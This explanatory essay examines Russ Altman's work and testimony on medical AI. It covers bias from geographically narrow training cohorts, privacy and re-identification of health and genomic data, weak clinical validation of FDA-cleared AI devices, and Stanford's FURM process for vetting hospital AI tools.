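# Russ Altman on the risks of AI in medicine: bias, validation and trust

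## Altman's work and his early account of the obstacles

Russ Altman is a physician and professor at Stanford University who builds AI tools for medicine and studies why people respond differently to the same drug. He thinks AI already helps patients, and that future benefits depend on representative data and thorough evaluation of each tool. He made roughly this argument in his written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI’s Potential to Deliver Better Patient Care and Accelerate Drug Discovery* (2025).

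Altman has an MD and a PhD in medical information sciences, both from Stanford. He is board certified in internal medicine and in clinical informatics, the specialty that deals with data and software in patient care, according to Stanford HAI's *Russ Altman* page. Much of his research is in pharmacogenomics, the study of how a person's genes affect their response to drugs, and he advises on patient cases as an attending physician in Stanford's pharmacogenomics consult service.

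A researcher in that field learns early why it matters whose data a model has learned from. The liver enzyme CYP2D6 breaks down more than 20% of the drugs in clinical use, and some people carry extra copies of its gene and clear those drugs unusually fast. *Transfer learning enables prediction of CYP2D6 haplotype function* (McInnes, Dalton and colleagues, 2020), which Altman co-wrote, reports that the share of such people ranges from 1.4% to 21.2% depending on the population. A dosing rule developed in a population at one end of that range would work badly for a population at the other end.

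His other roles are mostly about how people should build and judge such tools. He is associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). He also co-leads RAISE-Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health), which HAI and Stanford's medical school launched to work on the ethics and safety of AI in medicine (Stanford HAI, 2023). He has chaired the board of scientists that advises the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, and he helps lead an FDA-supported research centre. On his web page, *Russ B. Altman, MD, PhD*, he lists himself as a co-founder of Personalis, a Nasdaq-listed genomics company.

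### How a medical AI model is made, and where it can go wrong

To build a program that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, for example, developers start with thousands of old scans that a radiologist has labelled "bleed" or "no bleed". These scans are the program's training data, meaning the patient records, images or text from which an AI model learns patterns. The patients form a cohort, a defined group whose data go into a study or a model. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. The review *Bias in medical AI* distinguishes it from unsupervised learning, in which the software looks for patterns without knowing the outcomes.

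The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It turns each scan into a score between 0 and 1. The training software compares the score with the label, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next scan, many thousands of times over, without anyone writing down what a bleed looks like.

Bias can enter at this stage, before any testing. If the scans come from a few hospitals, the model learns what bleeding looks like in those hospitals' patients and on their scanners. If one hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular machine, the model may learn to recognise the machine. And if the radiologists missed bleeds more often in some group of patients, the model learns from their labels to miss them too. Patient cohorts are very unevenly spread across countries. In *Characterizing patients who benefit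 from mature medical AI models in real-world clinical applications* (2026), 95.1% of the cohorts came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none came from a low-income country.

Privacy is at risk from the same moment, because every scan comes from a patient. Hospitals usually de-identify data before releasing it, by removing names and other direct identifiers. Re-identification means working out whose record it is, usually by matching it with other data.

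The developers then test the finished model on labelled scans they kept out of training. They pick a threshold, say 0.5, above which a score counts as an alarm, and work out two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of clean scans that don't. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, and a single figure for "accuracy" can hide this tradeoff.

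A test is weak if its data resemble the training data too closely. Scans from the same hospitals share the same scanners and labelling habits, so a model that has learned a local quirk will still pass. A buyer elsewhere needs to know the model's generalizability, or how well it keeps its accuracy on patients and hospitals unlike those it was trained on. External validation tests the finished model on data from a place or population that played no part in its training. Prospective validation is stricter in another way, because researchers fix a plan in advance and test the model on new patients as they arrive. Neither guarantees good subgroup performance, which is the model's accuracy within groups defined by, for example, sex, race or region. Researchers can check that only by measuring accuracy separately for each group.

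Medical AI can be tested widely. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports a test of CINA, a program that detects bleeding inside the skull, on data from 44 US states and 204 cities. CINA also detects blocked large arteries in the brain, and the scans used to test this came from 40 states and 158 cities. This is good evidence that the program works across the US. It is weaker evidence that the program works for patients of different ages or races, since a cohort can cover 44 states and still contain few people from a given group.

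Even without bias, a model's alarms can be less reliable in one setting than in another. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity everywhere (the numbers are invented). In an emergency department where 10 scans in 100 show a bleed, it raises 9 true alarms and about 4.5 false ones, so two alarms in three are right. In an outpatient clinic where only 1 scan in 100 shows a bleed, it raises 0.9 true alarms and about 5 false ones. Only roughly 15% of alarms are then right, and the staff will soon learn to ignore them. This is one reason a hospital can't rely entirely on a test done elsewhere.

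Finally, the hospital connects the model to its scanners, and any scan that scores above the threshold moves to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist opens one of these scans and sees no bleed. The model may have detected something faint, or it may have reacted to a smudge. Opacity, the difficulty a user has in seeing why a model produced a given output, begins to matter to a patient here. Privacy is also a concern again if the hospital has to send the scans to a vendor's computers for analysis.

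### The 2016 interview

Altman's public remarks from a decade ago are mostly about the promise of AI in medicine. The writer Mike Barlow interviewed him and other specialists for *AI and medicine* (2016), a report on the prospects for AI in health care. Altman appears in two short passages.

In one, he starts with how long it takes to train a person in medicine or biology, both very complicated fields, and finds it "intriguing" that computers might come to rival humans at recognising new knowledge and using it for discovery. In the other, he says machine learning, particularly neural networks, is especially useful for finding patterns in large sets of biological data. The emphasis is on research. He still had the idea in mind seven years later, when he predicted in Stanford Medicine's *Cautiously optimistic* that AI would turn from a tool for analysing data into something like a colleague,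 able to form hypotheses, test them and report the results.

Barlow also covers obstacles at length, including privacy, liability, regulation, badly designed payment systems and data that fail to represent patients. These points came from other interviewees, not Altman, but they show which worries people were already discussing when he drew up his own list the following year.

### The 2017 article: technical challenges

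That list is in Altman (2017), *Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for interpreting complex medical datasets*, a two-page piece in *Clinical Pharmacology and Therapeutics*. Its abstract begins with what the algorithms do well: finding hidden patterns, classifying things by their measured characteristics, and linking similar patients, diseases or drugs. It then lists three technical challenges and five social ones.

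The technical challenges are complex and heterogeneous datasets, noisy datasets, and explaining the output to users. The CYP2D6 paper, which came three years later, involves all three and is a useful example because the problem is small enough to follow.

The gene for the enzyme has more than 130 known versions. Experts had not settled how well the enzyme works for over 70 of them, so a patient who carries one of those gets no dosing guidance from the standard scheme. McInnes and colleagues built a model, Hubble.2D6, to predict from the DNA sequence whether a version has normal, decreased or no function.

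Heterogeneity means that the data come in kinds that don't naturally fit together. A hospital record holds laboratory values, billing codes, typed notes and images. The Hubble.2D6 team had DNA sequences, laboratory measurements from liver tissue and very few expert classifications, so they trained the model in stages, first on 50,000 simulated pairs of gene versions, then on 249 liver samples, and finally on 31 versions of known function. They also added annotations to the DNA, such as whether a given change is rare in the population. The model correctly classified 88% of 25 held-out versions with both the staged training and the annotations, compared with 28% with neither.

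The 88% accuracy is uncertain because the test had only 25 cases, so each error lowered the score by four percentage points. A conventional 95% confidence interval for 22 correct answers out of 25 is about 70% to 96%. (The paper's count is slightly off, since 88% implies three errors and the text describes two.) Nobody could do much about the small sample, given how few gene versions had a known function, but it shows how scarce medical data makes test results less certain.

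Noise is error and random variation in measurements. In a hospital, that might be a wrong diagnosis code or a test that nobody ordered. In this study, it came from laboratories getting substantially different activity readings for the same version of the gene. The team excluded one version whose measured activity was 28 times the reference value. For held-out versions that experts had already classified, the model's predictions explained 71% of the variation in laboratory measurements. For unclassified versions, the ones for which a doctor would want a prediction, the figure fell to 47.5%. The team attributed the drop to the same inconsistent evidence that had kept experts from classifying these versions.

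To explain the model's output, the team used DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's response to a given sequence with its response to a reference sequence and scores the importance of each input. Four of the unclassified versions carry mutations that very probably destroy the enzyme, but the model predicted "no function" for only one of them and "decreased function" for the other three. The difference between no function and decreased function matters for a drug like codeine, which the enzyme has to convert into morphine before it relieves pain. The importance scores helped specialists locate the mistake by showing that the model had given the destructive mutations in those three versions much less weight. The scores didn't show why, though the specialists suspect that the model gives less weight to mutations that weren't in its training data. A doctor with a patient waiting would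 probably get little from a chart of importance scores.

### The 2017 article: social challenges

The five social challenges that Altman names but does not explain in the abstract are intellectual property, data provenance, regulatory issues, economics and liability. The bleed detector shows what each involves in practice, and several of Barlow's interviewees had described the same difficulties from their own experience.

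- Intellectual property is a question of who owns what. If a hospital's scans train a company's product, the hospital, the radiologists who wrote the labels and the patients might all feel entitled to something. Balaji Krishnapuram, then at IBM Watson Health, listed confusion over the ownership of medical data among the main obstacles to adoption. There is a cost to safety too, because a company that treats its training data as a trade secret makes it hard for outsiders to find out whom the model was trained on.

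- Data provenance is the history of a record: where it came from, who made it and what has happened to it since. Without that history nobody can say whether the training cohort resembles the patients in the next hospital, or whether some of the "new" test scans belong to patients from the training set. Lynda Chin of the University of Texas System described medical data as scattered, unshared and unstandardised, with each store too small and too narrow to train a good system.

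- On regulation, Josh Patterson of the software company Skymind complained that nobody can simply drop new software into a medical monitor, and that the rules weigh most on small firms. This is a developer's view. The same rules are also one of the few things that can force a developer to produce evidence before a product reaches patients.

- Economics decides whether a working tool ever gets used. Krishnapuram pointed out that the payment system revolved around the volume of care. Under such a system, software that spares patients a scan or a visit can cost a hospital money even when it is good for them.

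- Liability is unsettled when the detector misses a bleed and the radiologist, reassured, misses it as well. The injured patient could blame the radiologist, the hospital or the manufacturer. Opacity makes this worse, since a doctor who can't see the reason for an output will struggle to show that it was sensible to follow it.

The words "bias" and "privacy" do not appear in the 2017 abstract, but it lists eight challenges in only two sentences, so their absence doesn't show that Altman overlooked them. Provenance is related to both, since checking for bias and checking that patients agreed to a use of their data both begin with where the data came from. His later statements are explicit. In 2020 he published a study with Amit Kaushal and Curtis Langlotz of where the patients in US training data lived, and in his 2023 statement for Stanford Medicine he called concerns about privacy, fairness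 and justice "reasonable" and asked AI researchers to keep them "front of mind". He may have had these concerns well before he stated them publicly.

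## Biased training data and patient privacy

### How a gap in the data becomes a missed diagnosis

Suppose a model that detects a disease on scans has a sensitivity of 92% in group A and 80% in group B (the numbers are invented). Its developers test it on patients with the disease, 90% of them from group A. The overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80, or 90.8%, which looks fine. At a clinic where half of the patients with the disease belong to group B, the same model finds only 86% of cases. Even that average doesn't show the difference between the groups. The model misses 20 of every 100 sick patients in group B and 8 of every 100 in group A, so a sick person in group B is two and a half times as likely to go undiagnosed.

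Such a gap can arise because training reduces the total error over all the examples. If group B supplies a tenth of them, a sign of disease that appears only in group B has little effect on the total, and the model may never learn it. In the Scientific American opinion article *Health Care AI Systems Are Biased*, Altman and his Stanford colleagues Amit Kaushal and Curtis Langlotz note that models trained mostly on one sex read chest X-rays less well for the other. They also say researchers are concerned that skin-cancer models trained mainly on light skin perform worse on darker skin, but they don't present this as a finding yet.

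### The 2020 count

Altman's main evidence about bias is a short research letter in the medical journal JAMA. In *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) examined where the patients in US training data came from. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for articles from 2015 to 2019 about deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) trained on data from US patients for image-based diagnostic tasks. The articles came from radiology, ophthalmology, dermatology, pathology, gastroenterology and cardiology.

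The policy brief *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) reports that 74 studies qualified and that 56 of them used at least one cohort from an identifiable place. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Those three states have about a fifth of the US population. Pennsylvania appeared in 5 studies, Maryland in 4, and eleven other states in one or two each. The remaining 34 states did not appear. Florida was absent and Texas appeared only once, although they are two of the three most populous states.

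About 71% of the 56 studies used patients from at least one of the three leading states, and some 60% used patients only from those states, according to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020). Altman said there that this might matter because "geography correlates to a zillion things relative to health," such as diet, weather and exposure to toxic chemicals. But geography is only a rough stand-in for these things. A Californian cohort may well include more Asian and Hispanic patients than a national one, so counting studies by state can't show which groups were missing.

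It also counted studies, not patients, so a cohort of 200 people counted as much as a cohort of 200,000. The authors were careless about this when they wrote for wider audiences. In the policy brief they attribute the "vast majority" of the health data to three states, and in the opinion article they attribute "most of the data" to those states. Their numbers only support a claim about most of the studies.

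The researchers did not measure harm, for example by testing a model trained in Boston on patients in Alabama. Altman acknowledged at the time that researchers still had to find out what effect the biases had and whether removing them was worth a large investment. The geographic concentration of training data may partly reflect which centres share their data. Langlotz told Stanford HAI that Stanford had made more diagnostic datasets freely available than any other centre "by far", and researchers tend to use the data they can get.

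### What Altman told the Senate

Citing only the 2020 letter, Altman told the Senate committee in October 2025 that research shows "over 50% of AI systems" are trained on data from just three states.

Altman's figure holds up. The group of 56 studies excludes 18 of the 74 because they used only cohorts that spanned several states. With those 18 included, about 40 of the 74 studies, or 54%, used an identifiable cohort from California, Massachusetts or New York. But his wording, "AI systems" in the present tense, is too broad, because the letter covered only published, image-based diagnostic models from 2015 to 2019. It did not cover the systems hospitals were running in 2025, models that work from laboratory values, or language models. Altman also used the figure to support a recommendation about drug discovery, on which a count of image-reading models has little bearing. His evidence supports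 a narrower claim, that over half of the published US studies of image-based diagnostic models in those five years drew on patients from those three states.

Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025) overstate the letter's findings further in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, citing it for a figure of 70–90%. The upper end may come from adding 22, 15 and 14 and dividing by 56, which gives 91% but counts some studies more than once.

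### What newer reviews add

Otokiti and colleagues reviewed 390 studies of clinical models from around the world and found that 84% gave no racial breakdown of the training cohort and 31% gave no gender breakdown. Among the 70 US studies, the figures were 44% and 23%. These figures measure only reporting, and a cohort can still have been diverse even if the paper left out race. But a hospital can't tell from such a paper whether the model was trained on patients like its own. Only 16% of the models used open data that an outsider could inspect.

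In a more recent review, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) examined the patients themselves. They started with 510 studies of models approved for or already in clinical use, but had to drop 339, about two-thirds, because the demographic or performance data were incomplete. Of the remaining studies that gave a location, 28.7% had Chinese patients and 18.9% had American patients, mostly from affluent areas in both countries. Of the 83 that reported sex, 53 had a moderate or severe imbalance. The figures on race are weaker because Chen, Li and Lin inferred race from the patients' country when a paper didn't report it.

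They also compared the models with clinicians. In the country or city where they were developed, models were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, models scored 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is closer to the missing evidence of harm than anything in the 2020 letter, but it still falls short. The two comparisons involve different studies and diseases, so the drop of almost nine points doesn't measure how a single model's accuracy changes when it is used somewhere new. In lower-middle-income countries, models scored 5.5 points below clinicians, but only about eight studies came from these countries, too few to support a conclusion.

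A smaller experiment did test the same models in more than one country. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Bachina, Garin and colleagues trained models to recognise a patient's sex, age or race from chest X-rays, using collections from Stanford, Boston and Bethesda in Maryland. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the race models scored above 0.82 even on US collections they hadn't trained on. Abroad, their predictions differed widely from the racial make-up of each country. The sex and age models mostly worked well there. A model can therefore pass an external test within the US and still depend on something that holds only in the US.

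Neither review includes a new count by state, so the 2020 figures have not really been updated. Newer software seems no better documented. According to *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, 19 of 30 studies used US data, and only 4 described their patients' demographics.

### More diverse data or more local testing

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz want hospitals to share far more data, and in the opinion article they explain why hospitals share so little now. A patient of theirs, a veteran, asked why the military could follow one car in a convoy on the other side of the world when his doctor couldn't see a CT scan from the hospital across the street. Privacy laws give hospitals strong reasons to hold on to data and impose severe penalties for a mistake in sharing it. Hospitals also have a business reason not to share, since in a study the article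 cites, those that shared data were more likely to lose patients to local competitors. Record systems often can't exchange files even when hospitals want them to. After two decades of watching technology companies use personal data, the public distrusts anyone who wants to pool it, even for a good cause.

The authors cite clinical trials as a precedent for change. Trials long enrolled too few women and members of minority groups, and evidence built up that these patients got less benefit and more side effects from approved drugs. Research agencies, the drug industry and Congress, which passed a law in 1993, all worked to correct this, but the authors consider the work unfinished.

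The comparison with clinical trials is a good guide to the politics but less exact about the science. The patients in a model's training data shape the model itself, whereas a drug trial only shows how well a drug works and doesn't change the drug. Trial participants are more like the patients on whom developers test the finished model, so the history of trials is at least as good an argument for diverse testing as for diverse training.

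The authors concede that diverse training data do not guarantee an unbiased model. Developers may frame a problem from the majority's point of view or make biased assumptions about the data, and people can use a model's output in biased ways. Adding more scans does not correct faulty labels either. If radiologists miss more bleeds in group B, training on ten thousand more scans that they labeled will only reinforce the mistake.

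Chen and colleagues put more weight on hospitals testing existing models on their own patients and adapting them, rather than waiting for one that works everywhere. The clinic in the opening example could lower the threshold to catch more of the disease in group B and accept more false alarms. It could also train the model further on local scans. Chen and colleagues add that a model that only matches clinicians may still be valuable where specialists are scarce, but warn that matching overworked clinicians with poor equipment is a low bar.

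Local testing covers the clinic's own scanners and staff, which no national dataset can do, but it requires many patients. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a clinic needs about 250 patients from group B who have the disease. If 1 scan in 100 shows the disease, that means roughly 25,000 scans of group B patients, each with a reliable label. A big university hospital might manage this, but a small rural hospital in one of the 34 missing states would have to pool data with others, so local testing reduces the need for sharing but doesn't remove it. Developers can do some of the testing for all clinics. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites the 34 missing states in presenting its own test on scans from 44 states.

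Pooled data need checking too. Whitney (2023) compared the patients in a shared US archive of medical images, set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, with both the census and official counts of positive cases. The study measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which on its usual scale is 0 when two populations have the same make-up and 1 when they have nothing in common. Making both comparisons was sensible because an archive that mirrors the whole population may still misrepresent the people who catch the disease.

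### POPDx by the same standard

Altman's own group has built a model on a narrow cohort. In his testimony, Altman described a prototype that predicts a patient's risk of every disease from medical records and other data, as a first step towards a dashboard for physicians. The prototype is POPDx, which he published with two colleagues in 2023. It covers 392,246 participants in UK Biobank, a British research collection, and estimates each person's probability of having each disease. The version used for *Genetic association studies using disease liabilities from deep neural networks* had 1,538 disease categories.

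According to *Rare variant contribution to human disease in 281,104 UK Biobank exomes*, UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 in the UK between 2006 and 2010. If a cohort from three American states is too narrow to represent the other 47, a British cohort has a similar problem. Even 392,246 middle-aged and older British volunteers are a poor guide to the risks of a 25-year-old in Mississippi. Diagnosis codes also reflect how a country's doctors record and bill for care, so a model may partly learn British administrative practices.

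It was fair for the genetics team to train and test POPDx within UK Biobank, because they were studying UK Biobank's participants. A dashboard in an American clinic would first need external validation on American patients, with accuracy measured separately by age and race. Altman calls the system a prototype, so he isn't claiming that it is ready. Still, he presented it to the senators as an example of AI's promise in the same testimony where he complained about data from three states. Only the title of a paper in a footnote shows that its patients came from UK Biobank.

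UK Biobank's participants gave informed consent, and researchers apply to use the data. Most patients whose scans and records are held by American hospitals have never given comparable consent, so a national sharing scheme would have to protect them in some other way.

### How de-identified records get their names back

Altman wrote about medical privacy long before he wrote about geographic bias. *Using binning to maintain confidentiality of medical data* (Lin, Hewett and Altman, 2002) dealt with binning, one of the basic techniques, which replaces an exact value with a range. An age of 43 becomes 40–49, for example, so more people share the same entry.

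In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by matching his birth date, sex and postal code with a voter list. In a hypothetical postal area with 30,000 residents, 80 years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations, so most residents have a combination that no one else there shares. Less precise records make this kind of matching harder. If a record gives only the year of birth, sex and a wider region of 300,000 people, there are 160 combinations, each shared by nearly 1,900 people on average.

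HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. A hospital can remove a fixed list of identifiers, including names, exact dates and most of the postal code, or a qualified statistician can certify that the remaining risk of re-identification is very small. *Setting the Record Straight* (2014), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that commentators had overstated the research on re-identification and that the risk from properly de-identified data is much lower than they suggested. This is fairly convincing for ordinary records with coarse details, since an attacker also needs a reliable list of named people to match them against.

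DNA is much harder to anonymize. In 2004 Zhen Lin, Art Owen and Altman estimated in the journal Science that 30 to 80 single-letter differences in DNA could be enough to single out one person. A rough calculation shows why so few are enough. At each such position a person has one of three combinations of letters. If both letters are equally common, 25%, 50% and 25% of people have each combination, and two unrelated people match with probability 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25², or 0.375. Over 30 independent positions, the chance of a complete match is 0.375³⁰, or about 2 in 10 trillion, and the world has about 8 billion people. If the rarer letter has a frequency of just 10%, matches at each position are more likely, and it takes about 80 positions to reach a similar figure. A research genome contains millions of such positions.

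A unique profile still isn't a name. Somebody has to link it to one, and two later studies showed how that could happen.

In 2008 researchers reported that pooling people's DNA data did not hide who was in the pool. Each person shifts the pool's averages slightly towards their own DNA, and these shifts add up over many thousands of DNA positions. Anyone who had a person's DNA profile could therefore work out whether that person had taken part in a study, and so perhaps whether they had the disease being studied. The US National Institutes of Health took down two public databases covering more than 60,000 patients, the Los Angeles Times reported in *DNA profiles blocked from public access*. Officials knew of no privacy breach, but 140 people or institutions had already downloaded the data, and there was no way to get the copies back. "It's a big deal," Altman told the newspaper, because a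 carefully designed privacy protocol was suddenly in doubt.

The second study, *Identifying personal genomes by surname inference* (2013), recovered surnames from supposedly anonymous genomes. Fathers pass their Y chromosome to their sons, and in many families they also pass on their surname. The researchers read repeated stretches of the Y chromosome and looked them up in public genealogy databases to find the surnames. Adding a man's age and state could then narrow the search to him. The method required only free, public internet resources.

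Altman and several colleagues responded in Science that year with a letter on societal safeguards. Such safeguards limit what people may do with data, so they can work even if identification remains possible. For example, a contract can forbid researchers to look for names. A 2008 US law bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, which limits the harm if someone is identified.

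### Whether de-identification can bear the weight

In the 2020 brief, Kaushal and colleagues proposed federal datasets, regional consortia and pilot schemes for sharing data. They wrote that privacy must stay "at the forefront" but did not explain how. Altman was slightly more specific in 2025, when he asked Congress to give hospitals across the country incentives to contribute "secure, de-identified datasets under clear governance".

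De-identification can probably provide most of the privacy protection needed for a collection of head scans with approximate ages and regions. Scans can reveal personal traits, and the models of Bachina and colleagues identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, but thousands of people share a sex and an age band. Typed notes are riskier, since one sentence about an unusual accident can identify a patient. De-identification fails almost by definition for whole genomes, because a genome is itself an identifier. Altman's own work from 2004 is among the best reasons to think so. The studies of 2008 and 2013 are more than a decade old, and genealogy databases have grown a great deal since.

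So a lot depends on "clear governance", which Altman did not spell out. Current law provides little of it. Once data qualify as de-identified, HIPAA stops applying and the holder may use them for any purpose (McGraw, 2012), so any ban on re-identification would have to come from contracts or new legislation. Another option is federated learning, which Chen and colleagues recommend for adapting models to new regions. Each hospital keeps its data, trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the adjusted weights. This avoids a central store that someone could copy or steal, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to inspect the cohort for gaps or bad labels.

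Reducing bias and protecting privacy conflict most directly for small groups, whose members are often missing from training data and are also the easiest to identify. A shared dataset might list every patient's state, sex, race and approximate age, and include exactly three Native American women in their eighties from Vermont. A neighbour could guess who they are. Merging them into a broader category would protect them, but then nobody could check how well the model works for patients like them.

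## Evaluating AI tools in hospitals and drug development

A model trained on a narrow cohort may still work well for other patients, but the only way to find out is to test it on them. Accuracy on stored data from the training hospitals is the weakest evidence, and external and prospective validation are stronger. All three measure how often the model is right, but not whether patients are better off.

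Showing that an AI tool helps patients takes a study of their health. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could be right every time and still save nobody if it goes off after doctors have started treatment, or if it flags 40 patients on a shift when nurses have time for 10. The clearest test is to assign the alarm to patients at random and compare death rates. A good result can go out of date as hospitals replace equipment and their patients change, so someone has to keep measuring after adoption.

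A tool can also be inaccurate once it is in use. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial alarm, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

### What Altman asked for

In his written testimony of 9 October 2025, Altman told the Senate committee that the full benefits of AI will come only if health systems build interdisciplinary teams to evaluate tools thoroughly for "clinical effectiveness and safety". He described vetting tools before use, training users and monitoring afterwards. "Effectiveness" in medicine usually means patients do better, so he may have had health outcomes in mind, but he didn't say what kind of study would show that a tool is effective. He didn't use the word "prospective" in the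 testimony, or ask for randomized trials or accuracy figures by subgroup.

Altman also left the evaluation of hospital AI tools to hospitals. His four recommendations to Congress all concern drug discovery. He said that every healthcare organization "should" set up a process like Stanford's for hospital tools, but he didn't ask for a law to require it. *Senate HELP Committee Holds Hearing on the Potential Uses of AI* (jgalvan, 2025), a short account of the hearing, reports that he talked about diagnosis, scheduling and paperwork. It doesn't mention validation, but it is mostly about education and jobs, so the omission is only weak evidence that he didn't discuss it.

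### What the public record shows about AI devices

A study that Altman cited for a different point makes a strong case for vetting. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents on all 903 AI-enabled devices the agency had listed by the end of August 2024. About 97% had reached the market by the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't always need to test it clinically.

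Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices (56%) and stated that they had done none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, it is unclear from the documents whether they did one. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization, and 12 were randomized. The design of the remaining 259 is unknown. The public record therefore shows a prospective test for only 53 of the 903 devices, or about 6%, though the real number may well be higher. Information on sex subgroups was available for 145 of the studies and on age subgroups for 117.

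Altman cited this study only for the fact that over 75% of the devices are for medical imaging, which he said reflects "strong performance in pattern recognition". Many of the devices with reported performance scores had high ones, but manufacturers gave a sensitivity for only 183. He didn't tell the senators the study's main finding, that the public information was often too limited to judge whether a device would work on other patients. That finding would have been the best evidence in his testimony for the vetting he recommended.

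Devices without a reported clinical study seem more likely to be recalled. Windecker and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. But manufacturers had also recalled 12% of devices that combine software with hardware and only 2% of software-only devices, so some of the difference may come from the type of product. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) also found that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

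Recalls are less useful for judging which kind of study is best. Lee and colleagues (2025) found an average of 3.4 recalls per device without reported validation, against 1.9 for devices with retrospective validation and 2.0 for those with prospective validation, so prospective testing had no advantage over retrospective testing on that measure. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. But a recall depends on somebody noticing the error, so a model that misses more disease in one group of patients may never be recalled.

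There is even less evidence about patients' health. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined the 1,357 devices authorized by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to registered trials. In three of those trials, the main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Both counts are probably too low, because the researchers found trials through registry numbers on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed many that began later. But even if ten times as many devices had trials that measured such outcomes, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

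### How the FURM assessment works

Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking themselves. Altman recommends that they use the FURM assessment, Stanford Health Care's review of whether an AI tool is fair, useful and reliable. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), which Altman did not co-author, describes the process in detail.

A review begins when a doctor, researcher or vendor brings a proposed tool to the hospital's data science team. A coordinator runs the review, and clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators each take charge of a part.

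In Stage 1, the team assesses whether the hospital should want the tool. The team draws a diagram of who would do what in response to the model's output, then runs a simulation that combines the model's error rates with the number of staff available. The simulation would reveal, for example, that a sepsis alarm flags 40 patients when nurses can see only 10. Financial analysts estimate the cost of the tool and of the care it leads to. Ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about questions such as who is responsible if the model fails, whether it works less well for some groups, and what patients should be told.

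Stage 2 is for planning how to install the tool. The team plans a test on the hospital's own past records, decides where the software will run, and finds people to take responsibility for the tool and its budget.

In Stage 3, the team plans tests on new patients. In a "silent" deployment, the model runs on current patients but nobody on the ward sees its output, so the team can check that it behaves as it did on old records. In a "loud" deployment, staff act on the output, sometimes with randomization, and the team measures what happens to patients. A monitoring plan then sets how often to recheck the model and when to retrain or retire it. Altman recommended a process like this to every hospital, so he in effect endorsed prospective testing, though he didn't name it.

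Patients contribute to this process but do not make the final decision. Their representatives help the ethicists find what the paper calls "value collisions", where groups disagree about how a tool should work. Altman told the senators that Stanford's patient and family advisory council also takes part. An executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders then reads the reports and recommends which tools should go ahead. Stanford researchers have since won funding to build a more patient-centred ethics review, according to Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*.

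Callahan and colleagues report what happened to the first six tools.

| Tool | Patients per year | Could it pay for itself? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding blocked leg arteries | about 1,400 | Yes | Moved to implementation |
| Improving records and billing codes | about 35,000 | Yes | Moved to implementation |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries on CT scans | about 5,800 | Yes | Had not advanced, no reason given |
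| Detecting sepsis that begins in hospital | about 2,700 | No | Had not advanced, missed cases too costly |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | No | Had not advanced, nurses too expensive |
| Finding heart attacks in the emergency department | about 150 | No | Not recommended, too few patients |

When the paper explains why a tool was held back, it cites cost or the number of patients. Two tools went ahead despite ethical concerns. The reviewers noted that the billing tool could raise patients' costs, and that the artery tool, which is meant to reduce missed cases among women and non-white patients, would mostly be used on white patients. The authors say they look for concerns a hospital can monitor or fix by changing how staff use the tool.

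### Whether other hospitals could do the same

Altman called Stanford's process "tried-and-tested" and said it shows that internal governance is "effective, scalable, and necessary". The paper he cited doesn't establish that such governance is effective. All six tools had been through Stage 1, but only one had been through Stages 2 and 3, and the paper reports no results for patients. Stanford may have learned more by the time he testified, but he cited nothing newer.

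He also said that a recommendation doesn't necessarily stop a tool from being used. The process can still be effective, since a review can help by changing how staff use a tool. At Stanford, the reports also go to the people who control approval and money, so an unfavorable one has consequences. The executives sit on the committees themselves, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). A hospital that copied the questions but not this arrangement might produce reports that anyone could ignore.

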